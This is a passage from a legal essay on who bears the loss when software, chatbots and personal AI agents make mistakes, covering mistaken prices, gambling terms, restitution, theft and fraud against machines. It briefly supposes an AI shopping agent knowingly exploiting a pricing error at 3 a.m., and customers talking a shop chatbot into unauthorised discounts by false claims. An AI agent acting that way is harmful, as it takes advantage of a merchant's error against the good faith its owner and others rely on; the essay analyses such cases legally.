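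Ooi would place the risk of a software failure on whoever deployed the software, unless the mistake was so obvious that the other side could not reasonably exploit it. Mik similarly argues that people who choose to use opaque technology must bear the risks. Under Ooi's rule, a shop would normally be bound by its pricing program's errors, but not by a £10 price for a laptop. Ooi regards the rule as consistent with *Quoine*, but that is true only if the mistake must be obvious to somebody before the contract forms, because the price in *Quoine* was 250 times too high, which would be obvious to anyone who looked at it.

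The rule would also work against owners of personal agents. If an agent orders three laptops when its owner asked for one, the owner has to pay for all three unless the shop should have noticed the mistake. Businesses can agree on something different in advance. A draft from the European Law Institute, a body that proposes model rules for Europe, offers them three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) explains that one of these is an action that departs from the limits the user set. Ordering the two extra laptops would meet that definition. However, the institute has not yet adopted the draft, and its terms would need changes to suit consumers.

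Cheong and Zou favour the law of *unconscionability*, which lets a court undo a deal when one party has exploited another's serious disadvantage. Courts traditionally look at what the stronger party knew about the particular victim. Cheong and Zou would ask whether a firm ought to have known that its opaque system was likely to harm its customers as a group.

They see the most promise in statutes. Under Australian consumer law, a court can condemn a "system of conduct" without identifying a particular victim. In 2024 the High Court of Australia applied this law to a college that had removed two checks on enrolment, knowing that unsuitable students would run up debts as a result. One judge inferred from the system that the college intended this. Courts in the United States consider both how unfairly the contract was made and how unfair its terms are, and strong evidence of one can make up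 for weak evidence of the other.

These laws mainly protect customers from companies, so they offer little to a shop that has mispriced a laptop. But they might apply to a professional reseller. The Australian provision covers buying goods in the course of trade as well as selling them, and a reseller who sets up software to search continuously for pricing errors arguably has a system of conduct.

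Cheong and Zou also describe a disagreement about timing. Some Australian judges have suggested that a person can act unconscionably by keeping a benefit they received innocently. Critics reply that the doctrine is about exploitation when the parties make the contract. Lord Mance and the majority in *Quoine* disagreed about much the same thing. The answer may decide the case for a buyer who discovers the mistake only after the software has made the purchase.

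### Agents that ask first

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are rivals and two of the best-known personal agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve".

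In November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its Dots AI agents buy things for subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). On 2 December OpenAI extended Wallet to a cheaper subscription and kept the approval step (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

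When the owner must approve each purchase, the knowledge problem hardly arises. An owner who sees a new laptop for £10 and approves the purchase is in the same position as Ben, even though software found the price. Some owners will approve without looking and may truthfully say they didn't notice the price, but a court could easily hold that they should have. The difficult cases will come when owners let agents buy without asking, and Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

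### A laptop bought at 3 a.m.

Suppose Gwen has a personal agent that can buy without her approval. She tells it to find her a good new laptop for up to £900 and goes to bed. That night an employee at a laptop shop mistakenly lists a £1,000 model at £10. The agent orders one at 3 a.m., and the shop's system accepts at once, forming a contract. Gwen sees the order at 7 a.m.

In Germany and California, the shop has a good chance of undoing the sale whatever Gwen knew, so the question of whose knowledge counts matters most in places such as England and Singapore, where an unsuspecting buyer normally keeps the bargain. Under the majority's test in *Quoine*, she would probably keep the laptop. Neither she nor the agent's engineers knew of the mistake before the contract formed, and her £900 limit suggests that she expected to pay a normal price. Under Lord Mance's test, she would probably lose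 it, because any reasonable person who saw the order would have realised that £10 was an error.

The agent's log for 3 a.m. might contain the words "probably a pricing error, ordering before it is corrected". If the agent is only a tool, this is not Gwen's knowledge, and Dhanoa's comparison with a lawyer supports the same conclusion unless Gwen read the log in time. But if a human assistant had written that note while shopping for her, the law might well hold it against her, and it would be odd if replacing the assistant with software improved her position. Under Lord Mance's test, a court could treat the log as evidence that the error was obvious without deciding whether software can know anything.

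If Gwen had told the agent to look for pricing mistakes and order before the shops noticed, she would lose under either test. She would have foreseen the type of mistake and used software to exploit it, which the majority said Boonen had not done. It shouldn't matter that she instructed the agent in plain English instead of code, because the majority's test also covers the person running the program.

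An instruction to buy anything priced at least 95% below normal is harder to judge. In one passage, the majority asked whether the programmer knew that only a mistaken party would accept the offer. Gwen could answer that some absurd prices are genuine, like the Minnesota shop's $1 fur coats. Under another passage, it seems enough that the programmer expected mistakes might happen and designed the program to exploit them. If Gwen had also told the agent to buy as many items as it could and list them for resale, she would have trouble persuading a court that she hoped for genuine sales.

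Under the majority's test, what Gwen does at 7 a.m. makes almost no difference. The contract formed at 3 a.m., so she can keep the laptop whether she emails the shop at once or says nothing and waits for the delivery. The result changes if the shop accepts orders only when it dispatches them. If it dispatches hers at 9 a.m., she will have known about the mistake for two hours before there is a contract, and letting the order stand is much like leaving a program running to exploit an error. If she tells the agent at 7.05 to order ten more, she knows about the mistake when she makes those purchases, so she is in the same position as Cara.

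Lord Mance would let the shop undo the original purchase and return Gwen's £10. If she had already resold the laptop, a court could protect an innocent buyer, as it could Cara's friend, and leave the shop to seek the money from Gwen. This is fairer than the majority's outcome, and it gives people no reason to have software hunt for bargains at night. But this remedy may not be available in England. The majority in *Quoine* noted that English cases seem, on balance, to deny that courts have any equitable power to set a contract aside for unilateral mistake.

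Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law could help the shop in a country that had adopted it. The guide to the law doesn't specify when the buyer must have known that the shop did not expect the result. Because the article prevents a buyer from *relying* on an unexpected output, the shop could argue that the relevant time is when Gwen insisted on delivery, after she had woken up.

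## Can the company's terms settle the matter in advance?

A shop would rather not depend on what Gwen knew at 7 a.m. Many of the rules on mistakes apply only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, so companies try to place the risk on the customer in their terms. Air Canada claimed to have such terms but never put them in evidence, so *Moffatt* offers little guidance on whether they work.

British gambling disputes are a much better guide. According to Maple in *Fighting Against the Odds*, bookmakers seldom pay without a fight and rely almost exclusively on terms that the gambler has not read. None of the cases below involved a chatbot, but in each one the company's software or staff made a mistake in the customer's favour and the company pointed to its terms, as a shop with a faulty chatbot would.

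### Four kinds of term

The simplest term is a *disclaimer*, usually a line near the chat window warning that the chatbot may be wrong. It doesn't cancel anything by itself, but a customer who has read it has less reason to believe an answer, which can weaken a claim for negligent misrepresentation, and less reason to treat the answer as a promise, which can weaken a claim in contract.

Under an *order-confirmation term*, the customer's order is only an offer, and there is no contract until the shop accepts it by confirming the order or shipping the goods. If the shop notices the £10 price before then, it can reject Ben's order and refund him without proving what he knew. But the shop's emails have to match its terms; a court treated the German petrol-generator seller's automatic "order confirmation" as an acceptance. The term also doesn't help after delivery, so MediaWorld could not have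 used it to get its iPads back.

Delaying acceptance doesn't suit bookmakers, because they need bets to be binding before the race starts. *James Robert Longley v PPB Entertainment Limited & Ors* (Ellenbogen, 2022) reproduces Paddy Power's terms, under which a bet is valid once the company's server accepts it and the customer can't cancel a confirmed bet. Paddy Power therefore needs another way to avoid being bound by its own mistakes.

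A company can try to settle the matter in advance with an *obvious-error clause*. The bookmaker Paddy Power reserves the right to "correct any obvious errors" and to void the bets concerned. If it displays a blatantly wrong price, such as one "materially different from those available in the general market", it settles the bet at the correct price. This resembles the law of mistake, except that the company only has to show that the error was obvious, not that the particular customer noticed it. Another part of the same clause applies even to customers who suspected nothing. Paddy Power does not have to pay winnings that result from *any* human error or software bug, and customers must return any such winnings they have already received.

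The fourth kind is a *ban on exploiting faults*. Paddy Power's customers must "immediately cease play" as soon as they suspect an error, and must report it. Ordinary contract law seldom requires a customer to do either. The company treats money it has credited by mistake as its own, held on trust by the customer, and may take it out of the customer's account. A company can do this without going to court, and can usually close the account too, which leaves the customer to sue. (Platforms that ban fake streams and reviews rely on much the same power.)

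One of Paddy Power's rules looks more like a punishment. If a customer doesn't report a mistaken credit, any winnings between the error and the report are invalid, "whether linked to the error or not". The company has an obvious interest in recovering its money, but it is hard to see what entitles it to winnings unrelated to the mistake.

### Betfred and the cards that did not reset

On 26 January 2018, Andrew Green played a new blackjack game on Betfred's website for about five hours, placing side bets on "trophy cards". The jackpot paid 7,777 times the side bet. According to wildslaw's *Mr Green hits the Jackpot* (2021), the chance of winning it should have been about one in 545,000, but Green won it three times. A software error had stopped the game from resetting properly, so he collected far more trophy cards than he should have. If he had kept playing without a break, he would eventually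 have held only winning cards.

Andrew Green's screen showed £1,722,500.24, but he could not withdraw it. Two days later the bookmaker, Betfred, told him there had been a glitch and refused to pay. He sued, and in 2021 the High Court gave him judgment without a full trial.

Betfred relied on exclusions in three documents, and Mrs Justice Foster found that none of them covered what had happened. The general terms excluded liability for losses arising from "communications or system errors", which she took to mean visible failures, such as a lost connection. Mishcon de Reya's *Green v Betfred* (2021) explains that another document's clause on "payments made to you as a result of a defect or error" concerned money the player had already received. The game rules contained the line "a malfunction voids all pays and plays", but did not define a malfunction.

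The judge also held that the exclusions had never become part of the contract, because Betfred had not brought them to Green's attention. Green had accepted the software licence in 2013, and the note about malfunctions was at the very bottom of rules he did not have to open to play. For similar reasons, she held that the exclusions were unfair under consumer law. Betfred did not appeal, according to Wiggin's *High Court's summary judgment against Betfred sends a warning*.

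Under her ruling, a betting company may still be able to exclude liability for a hidden fault, but it would have to describe the possibility of such a fault and its consequences clearly, and draft the term "with great care and particularity".

### Paddy Power and the wrong jackpot

On 18 October 2020, Corrine Durber reached the jackpot round of a Paddy Power game called the Wild Hatter. She clicked to spin a wheel on her screen, and it stopped at the Monster Jackpot, £1,097,132.71. Paddy Power paid her £20,265.14, the amount of the Daily Jackpot. Its random number generator had picked the smaller prize, but somebody at the game's supplier had swapped the two jackpots when updating the animations seven weeks earlier. The fault, which the company's director of compliance called a "fairly minor display issue", had also affected 13 other players.

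Paddy Power relied on two clauses. Under the first, the random number generator decided every result, and if the screen differed from the company's records, "our records shall be regarded as definitive". Under the second, the company was not liable for "systems or communications errors" and could void the play.

Both clauses failed, as Ritchie (2025) explains in *Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited*. Under the rules of the game, players spun the wheel "to determine which of the offered jackpot tiers will be won". That contradicted the first clause, and under Paddy Power's terms the rules of a game took priority over its general conditions. The second clause failed because a person had made the mistake and the software had then done what it was programmed to do. Paddy Power had mentioned "human error" separately in other clauses, so leaving it out here counted against the company.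 Its terms also contained the broader clause on winnings paid through any human error, but the company didn't rely on it in this case.

Ritchie added that he would have reached the same result even if he had misread the clauses, because Paddy Power had not given Durber proper notice of them and they were unfair. The second clause would have let the company keep even the £20,265 that its generator had awarded her. He suggested milder alternatives, such as a clause that excludes only the excess caused by the error, or a rule that the company will check large wins before they count.

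### Notice, ambiguity and fairness

English courts have applied three tests to terms like these, and a company has to pass all of them.

Clicking "I agree" generally makes a company's ordinary terms binding, even on someone who never reads them. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in a 2024 National Lottery case. But a company must take reasonable steps to point out a term that is especially harsh or unusual. In an earlier case, Lord Denning thought that some clauses would need red ink and a red hand pointing to them. In a 2012 case, a spread-betting firm tried to charge a customer for trades made by a child on his account. The judge thought it would have "come close to a miracle" if the customer had read the relevant sentence in the 49-page agreement.

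The layout of the terms can matter a great deal. Ellenbogen thought Paddy Power's main error clause was prominent enough, because it had a clear title in the table of contents and came just after the clause on winnings. Ritchie thought the two clauses in Durber's case were hidden. They were on page 21 of 45, in a part of the terms whose clauses the index did not list. Durber had joined in 2011, and the company could not show that it had told her about its 2020 changes to the terms.

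The wording also matters, because under section 69 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, if a term could have different meanings, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails. A term about "pricing errors" or "system errors" obviously covers a price garbled by faulty software, but it is less clear that it covers a discount from a chatbot that was running normally when Dev talked it into one. A shop that wants to cancel such discounts should say so explicitly in its terms.

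Finally, an unfair term does not bind a consumer. Under section 62, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights, to the consumer's detriment. Good faith requires fair dealing and openness, with no "concealed pitfalls or traps". The Act lists terms that may be unfair, including those that unduly restrict the evidence available to a consumer. Government guidance gives the example of a term that makes a gas supplier's meter readings conclusive. Ritchie thought the term making Paddy Power's records "definitive" was similar, since no player could prove them wrong.

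EU law is similar, because the British rules grew out of the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms. The directive uses the same test of imbalance and good faith, and resolves doubts about a term's meaning in the consumer's favour. EU countries can give consumers more protection but not less. The EU's Court of Justice has held that national judges may not rewrite an unfair term to make it fair, so a shop that claims the right to cancel for any error can't count on a judge to narrow the clause to obvious errors.

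These laws protect consumers, so Cara, who bought 40 laptops to resell, might not qualify. Businesses can agree on much tougher terms with each other. But one idea from the European Law Institute's draft terms for businesses would also improve a consumer contract. Under one option that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer, a company can avoid being bound by an unexpected action of its automated system only if it promptly notifies the other side. MediaWorld, which took eleven days to email its customers, might have had difficulty meeting that requirement.

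### If the customer knew

Green and Durber did nothing wrong. Betfred seems to have accepted that Green could not have detected the fault, because his run of luck, though extremely unlikely, was possible without it. Ritchie found that no error would have been obvious to Durber. Their victories therefore give little support to someone who notices a fault and exploits it.

James Longley did notice the mistake in his bet. In September 2019 he phoned Paddy Power to bet £1,300 each way on a horse at 16/1. (An each-way bet is two equal bets, one on the horse to win and one on it to finish near the front.) The operator mistakenly told her colleagues the stake was £13,000 each way, they approved it, and she told him that £26,000 would leave his account. He agreed. The horse won and the company credited him with £286,000, but two days later it cut this to £28,600. He sued for the difference and lost.

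Ellenbogen found that the bettor had realised at once that someone had made a mistake. In about ten years, Paddy Power had never offered him a larger bet than he asked for. She concluded from the phone call that there was no contract for the larger bet, and that if there had been, the law of mistake would have stopped him from enforcing it. She also agreed with the Singapore judges that, in English law, a buyer loses only if they actually knew of the mistake, not if they merely should have known. She did not need to decide this, so her view doesn't bind other courts, but 4 Pump Court (2022), the chambers of Paddy Power's barrister, calls it the strongest judicial statement on the question so far.

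She also thought the error clause was fair. It applied only where there had been an error, the customer lost only a windfall, and she thought a reasonable customer would have agreed to it in a negotiation. This view too was unnecessary to the result, and Ritchie later found the case of little help because it was decided on the law of mistake. Still, the two judgments are fairly easy to reconcile, because Longley got the bet he had asked for, while Paddy Power's clauses would have deprived Durber of a prize she had won under the rules of the game.

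Wiggin infers from *Green* that a company may not need to signpost its exclusions as carefully if they target players who deliberately exploit a fault. That seems right, since few customers would be surprised that they can't keep the proceeds. But a broad clause covering all customers doesn't become fair because one of them turns out to be dishonest. Under section 62, courts assess fairness by the circumstances when the customer agreed to the term, normally long before the error. A company whose clause fails for this reason has to rely on the law of mistake instead.

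That may not be enough. Suppose Green had realized after an hour that the cards were not resetting, and had kept playing for that reason. The stakes and payouts were still what Betfred intended, and the fault was in how the software dealt the cards. A court that followed *Quoine* might therefore decide that Betfred was mistaken about its software, not about a term of the bet. A clear rule that players must stop and report a suspected fault would avoid this argument.

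### Can a disclaimer cancel a specific answer?

Suppose the laptop shop had displayed "Our assistant can make mistakes" under its chat window, and Ann had read this before asking about returns and getting the same answer of 90 days.

The shop can argue that it warned her. It can't read every conversation, and it told her in plain English not to trust the chatbot completely. The Hangzhou court counted conspicuous warnings in the app company's favour. There is some support in the Consumer Rights Act too. When a consumer buys a service, what the trader told them about it can become a term of the contract, but section 50 makes this subject to anything the trader said on the same occasion to qualify it. The shop would say that a line directly below the answer is such a qualification. (Section 50 doesn't cover goods like Ann's laptop, but a court might reason in the same way.)

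Ann replies that she can't tell from a warning about every answer whether 90 days is one of the mistakes. If she has to check each answer elsewhere, the chatbot is useless to her, which is close to what the Munich court told Google. Ritchie makes a similar point about roulette. A player who bets on 13 and sees the ball land on 13 doesn't expect to hear that it really landed on another number. The Act's list of possibly unfair terms also includes those that limit a trader's obligation to honour commitments made by its agents, and although a chatbot may not be an agent, its answer is still the shop's.

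Ann has the better argument. The warning should make her cautious about surprising answers, but it shouldn't stop her from relying on a definite, believable answer about the shop's own policy. The shop would be in a stronger position if the chatbot's answer had linked to the returns page and said that page was final. Even that might not be enough, since the chatbot in Moffatt's case linked to the correct rule and Air Canada still lost.

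A more specific notice would be much more useful against Dev. If the chat window had displayed "Our assistant cannot change prices", he could hardly have believed that the shop had authorised the assistant to give him 80% off. The notice would be good evidence of what he knew, whether or not it was a contract term.

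## Can it be a crime, and must the gain be paid back?

A shop may have already sent Dev the laptop before it cancels his discount, and a refund chatbot may have already paid out money that nobody was owed. The shop can usually get its property back without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, because restitution does not depend on fault. Criminal law becomes relevant when a customer lies to get the gain or knowingly keeps it. Countries differ much more on criminal liability than on repayment.

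There seems to be no reported prosecution of a customer for profiting from a language model's mistake. The nearest cases involve cash machines, bank accounts, video poker and cryptocurrency exchanges, so any conclusion about chatbots is a prediction.

### Paying it back

Suppose the shop accepts Ann's return and its refund software pays her £1,000 twice. English law has long allowed people to recover payments like the second one. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), an insurer paid a widow after forgetting that her husband's policy had lapsed. The court held that someone who pays money in the honest but mistaken belief that they owe it can recover it, however careless they were. So the shop keeps its claim even if it tested its refund software badly.

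Nobody at the shop believed anything about Ann's second refund, which makes it slightly awkward to say that the shop made a mistake. An English court would probably find the mistake in the assumptions of the people who set up the software, much as the majority in *Quoine* looked to the programmer. German law avoids this problem because section 812 of the Civil Code requires people to return what they have received without a legal ground. The shop only has to show that it did not owe Ann the money.

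Ann may have spent the money by then. In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), the House of Lords recognised a defence called *change of position*, under which a recipient need not repay if their circumstances have changed so much that repayment would be unjust. If Ann honestly thought the money was hers and took a holiday she would not otherwise have taken, she has a defence up to the cost of the holiday. If she paid her rent with it, she has no defence, because she would have paid the rent anyway and is still £1,000 better off.

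Courts can apply the defence to part of a sum. Two musicians who had played with Phil Collins received royalties for a whole live album although they had performed on only some of its tracks. In 2000 an English judge found that they had gradually come to live on the higher income, and let the company that paid them recover only half of the overpayment, by deducting it from their future royalties.

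A recipient who knows about the mistake cannot rely on the defence of change of position, which protects people who have arranged their lives around a reasonable belief that the money is theirs. Lord Goff said in *Lipkin Gorman* that the defence is not open to someone who paid the money away knowing the facts that entitled the claimant to recover it. German law reaches the same result by statute. Recipients who no longer have the benefit usually owe nothing, but section 819 of the Civil Code removes this protection from those who knew they had no right to the benefit.

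A strong suspicion that a payment was a mistake can be enough to lose the defence. In *Niru Battery v Milestone Trading* (2003), a bank employee had good reason to think that a large payment was a mistake and passed the money on without asking. The English Court of Appeal held that the bank had lost the defence, although the trial judge had not found the employee dishonest.

American law has a special rule for creditors, who can keep a mistaken payment of a debt if they had no notice of the mistake. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent almost $900 million. Some lenders kept about $500 million, which Revlon owed them but did not have to repay for another three years. A federal judge ruled for them, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2022, partly because a prudent lender would have asked why the money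 had arrived. If professional lenders have to ask about a surprising payment, a shopper who receives a refund for something they never bought can hardly claim that they don't.

A customer owes no restitution for a purchase while the contract stands, because the contract is the legal ground for keeping the goods. Finn therefore owes no restitution for his £600 laptop in England, and neither does Gwen under the majority's approach in *Quoine*. Ben has no valid contract, so he must return the laptop or pay what it was worth, and the shop must return his £10.

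### When keeping quiet is theft

In English law, theft means dishonestly appropriating property that belongs to someone else, intending to deprive them of it permanently. The law used to exclude some people who dishonestly kept money they had received by mistake. In *Moynes v Cooper* (1956), a labourer opened his wage packet at home, found about £7 too much in it and kept the money. The court held that this was not theft because he had no dishonest intention when he took the packet.

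Parliament closed the gap with section 5(4) of the Theft Act 1968. If a person gets property by another's mistake and is obliged to restore it, the law treats the property as still belonging to the other person, to the extent of that obligation. Intending not to restore it counts as intending to deprive the other person of it.

The Court of Appeal considered the section in *Attorney-General's Reference (No 1 of 1983)*. A policewoman's employer had mistakenly paid £74.74 into her bank account for overtime she had not worked, and the prosecution alleged that she found out and decided to say nothing. The court held that this could be theft, even though she had just left the money where it was. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, added that people should often be able to resolve such situations without the criminal law.

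The obligation must be a legal one. In *R v Gilks* (1972), a bookmaker paid a customer £106.63 for a horse he had not backed. Courts did not enforce gambling debts at the time, so the customer had no legal duty to repay and section 5(4) did not apply. (The court upheld his conviction on another ground, that the money had never become his.)

The section covers Ann's second refund. If she notices the payment and dishonestly decides to keep it, she is guilty of theft from that moment. The Australian state of Victoria copied the English provision, and a refund error there led to a prosecution. In 2021, the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com owed a Melbourne customer A$100. An employee typed an account number into the field for the amount, and the company sent about A$10.5 million and did not notice the mistake for seven months. By then, the customer and his partner had spent much of the money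 on houses and other purchases. He later pleaded guilty to theft.

German criminal law is much more lenient toward recipients who stay silent. In 2000, the Federal Court of Justice held that a person who uses money credited to their account by mistake does not commit fraud. Asking a bank to make a payment does not imply that the balance is correct, and customers have no general duty to tell the bank about its errors. The bank can still recover its money under civil law.

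Ben's situation is less clear than Ann's, because he paid the price the shop displayed. In the English case *Kaur v Chief Constable of Hampshire* (1981), a shopper found a pair of shoes with £6.99 marked on one and £4.99 on the other. She knew the higher price was probably right, took the pair to the till without hiding either label, and paid the £4.99 that the cashier asked for. The court quashed her conviction for theft, reasoning that the cashier's mistake made the contract at most voidable, so the shoes were hers once she had paid. Lord Lane warned courts against finding theft where ordinary people would not see it.

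*Kaur* is only partly reassuring. If Ben's contract is void rather than voidable, the laptop never became his. The House of Lords also held in later cases that a person can steal property even if its owner consents to the transfer, so guilt now depends almost entirely on whether the person was dishonest. In theory, Ben could therefore be guilty of theft in England.

In the United States, the law varies by state. Many states drew on the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute from the American Law Institute. The code covers anyone who knows they received property because of a mistake about its nature, amount or intended recipient and does not take reasonable steps to return it. A double refund involves a mistake about the amount. Selling Ben a laptop at the wrong price involves none of these mistakes, since the shop meant to send him that laptop.

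### Cash machines and a faulty overdraft

In the 1980s an Australian named Kennison closed his account with a South Australian bank but kept his card. He then used it to withdraw $200 from a cash machine that was offline. The bank had programmed its offline machines to pay up to $200 to anyone with a card and the correct PIN, without checking the account. Kennison argued that the bank had therefore consented to the withdrawal.

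The High Court of Australia upheld Kennison's conviction for larceny in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). The court thought it "quite unreal to infer" that the bank had consented to a withdrawal by someone with no account. The machine could not consent for the bank either, since no legal principle required the court to treat it like a person with authority to decide.

That is consistent with the rule that a chatbot's statement counts as the company's own, because contract and larceny have different tests. In a contract case, the court considers what a reasonable customer would have understood, while in a larceny case it considers whether the owner really agreed. Customers who reasonably believe what the machine tells them are safe under both tests, because they aren't acting dishonestly.

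The Chinese case of Xu Ting involved much more money. On 21 April 2006, Xu, a young migrant worker in Guangzhou with about 177 yuan in the bank, found a cash machine that deducted only one yuan from his account for each 1,000 it paid out. He made 171 withdrawals, took 175,000 yuan and left the city. In 2007 a court sentenced him to life in prison, then the minimum for stealing that much from a financial institution.

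The sentence caused a public outcry. Some Chinese lawyers argued that Xu had committed no crime and only owed the bank its money, since he had used his own card and PIN in front of a camera. The appeal court ordered a retrial. In March 2008 the trial court again found him guilty of theft, because he kept withdrawing money after discovering the fault and believed the bank would not notice. But it reduced his sentence to five years, citing the machine's error among other things, and ordered him to pay back 173,826 yuan.

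Luke Moore, from New South Wales, took far more but eventually went free. In 2010 he opened an account with St George Bank that had no agreed overdraft. A staff error let him overdraw it anyway, and over about two years he ran up a debt of more than A$2 million, spending some of the money on expensive cars. A jury convicted him of obtaining a financial advantage by deception, and the judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

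In *Moore v R* (2016), the state's Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction because Moore had not deceived the bank. The account's terms covered requests for more than the balance and let the bank decide whether to pay them and charge interest. Moore had made such requests, and the bank's system had paid them. His account statements accurately showed how much he owed, so he had hidden nothing. The following year, prosecutors in Sydney dropped charges against a student who had spent about A$4.6 million of another bank's money in the same way.

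Moore's prosecutors chose a charge that required deception, whereas Kennison's and Xu's only had to prove a taking without consent. Kennison was no longer his bank's customer when he used his card, while Moore was a customer whose contract covered overdrawing. Moore's account recorded his full debt, so the bank would have learned from his statements exactly what to demand, but Xu's recorded only a thousandth of his. These differences don't depend on how greedy each man was.

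A customer who uses a discount that a chatbot granted looks more like Moore than Xu, because the shop's records will show the order, the code and the price. This openness helps the customer against a charge of deception, but it helps less against a charge of theft in England, where openness is only one sign of honesty.

### Lying to a machine

Before 2007, it was difficult to prosecute people under English law for lying to machines, because the main offences required somebody to be deceived and courts doubted that a machine could be. The Fraud Act 2006, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, removed this problem. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to gain by it or to cause a loss. Section 2(5) extends this to statements submitted to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", with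 or without a human involved. Parliament had in mind devices such as chip-and-PIN terminals, but the wording also describes a chatbot.

The offence is complete when the person makes the statement. A customer who falsely tells a shop's chatbot that she is the manager, hoping for a discount, has committed it even if she doesn't get one.

A customer who just orders at a wrong price makes no obvious false statement. Silence is fraud under section 3 of the Act only if the person had a legal duty to speak, and buyers seldom owe sellers one. But a contract can create such a duty, so Paddy Power's term requiring customers to report suspected errors might make a gambler's silence criminal. No court seems to have decided this, and a term that is unfair to consumers could not create the duty, because it would not bind them.

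German law also needed a special offence, because ordinary fraud under section 263 of the Criminal Code requires someone to mislead a human being. Section 263a, dating from 1986, punishes people who cause a loss by affecting the result of data processing, for instance through incorrect data or some other unauthorised influence. This last category looks wide enough to cover anyone who exploits a machine. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice applied that category to a gambler who had illegally obtained a slot machine's program and used it to work out when to press a button.

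The court has since narrowed the offence by asking whether the same conduct towards a person would have been a deception. Under this test, a user who pesters a chatbot into giving a discount would not commit computer fraud, because pestering a sales assistant is not deception.

In the United States the usual charge is *wire fraud*, a scheme to get money or property by false statements sent electronically. The statement must be *material*, meaning capable of influencing the decision it was aimed at. Two cryptocurrency prosecutions have tested how this works when software makes the decision.

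In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg exploited Mango Markets, an exchange that ran automatically on a blockchain and let users borrow against their holdings there. He traded with himself to drive up the price of the exchange's token, MNGO. This inflated the apparent value of his holdings, and he borrowed about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency against them. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". In April 2024 a jury convicted him of wire fraud and of commodities fraud and manipulation. The verdict immediately raised doubts, with the lawyer Jonathan Schmalfeld saying in Bloomberg Tax's *Crypto Trader’s Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024) that Eisenberg "didn't even lie to the machine".

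Judge Arun Subramanian agreed in May 2025. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the government could pursue those two charges again.

The government had argued that pressing the "borrow" button implied a promise to repay and gave the impression that the collateral was valuable. Subramanian rejected both arguments. The exchange had no terms of service and no rule that borrowers must repay, and its software had measured the collateral's actual value at that moment, so Eisenberg had not made a false statement.

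Prosecutors have appealed Eisenberg's acquittal. In a brief of 22 December 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" itself conveys an intention to repay and that the exchange's user guide required borrowers to pay interest, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They also compared the exchange's algorithm to the programs that banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that humans controlled it and had paused it in response to the scheme. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

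The comparison with bank software matters most for chatbots, and it seems right. A false salary on an online loan application is a lie whether a clerk or a program reads it. But Subramanian found no false statement, and he did not hold that software cannot be misled.

The other case went further, because the data was false. In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, set a trap for trading bots on the Ethereum network with eight bait transactions. When the bots bundled their trades around the bait, the brothers sent a signed message with two important fields set to zero to a relay, software that passes bundles of transactions to those who approve them. The relay did not check those fields and revealed the bots' trades. The brothers then substituted their own trades and took about $25 million in 12 seconds.

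A jury could not agree on a verdict in 2025, and on 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that she found the false fields were not material because they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She also described Ethereum as an adversarial environment "with no terms of use". Clarke stressed that she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or broke laws that prosecutors had not charged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

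Like the judge in *Renault v Fleetpro*, Clarke considered whether the lie changed what the machine did. The brothers' lie did not, because the relay would have done the same with other nonsense in those fields. Eve's lie probably does, because a chatbot that refuses a discount to a customer and grants it to a "manager" has responded to the lie.

Neither acquittal offers much reassurance to people who exploit a shop's chatbot by lying. Both judges relied partly on the absence of rules, whereas most shops have terms of sale. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) adds that Subramanian treated what Mango's code allowed as relevant only to what happened on Mango. He judged Eisenberg's trading on other platforms by its effect on the wider market.

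### Can a chat message be hacking?

Computer-misuse laws punish people for accessing computers, or parts of computers, without permission, even if they told no lie. The main one in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers access "without authorization" and access that "exceeds" authorization.

In 2009 John Kane found a bug in a popular video-poker machine, the Game King. After winning a hand at low stakes, he could press a sequence of buttons, raise the stakes and make the machine pay the same win again at the higher rate. The bug worked only with an optional feature switched on, so Kane, a valued customer, asked casino staff to enable it. He and his friend Andre Nestor won hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Federal prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and with computer fraud.

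In 2012, a magistrate judge in *United States v. Kane* recommended dismissing the computer charge because the defendants were allowed to play the machines and pressed only buttons that any player could press. Prosecutors dropped that charge in 2013 and later dropped the rest of the case. No court made a final ruling on the issue, so *Kane* is weaker authority than its popularity with defence lawyers suggests.

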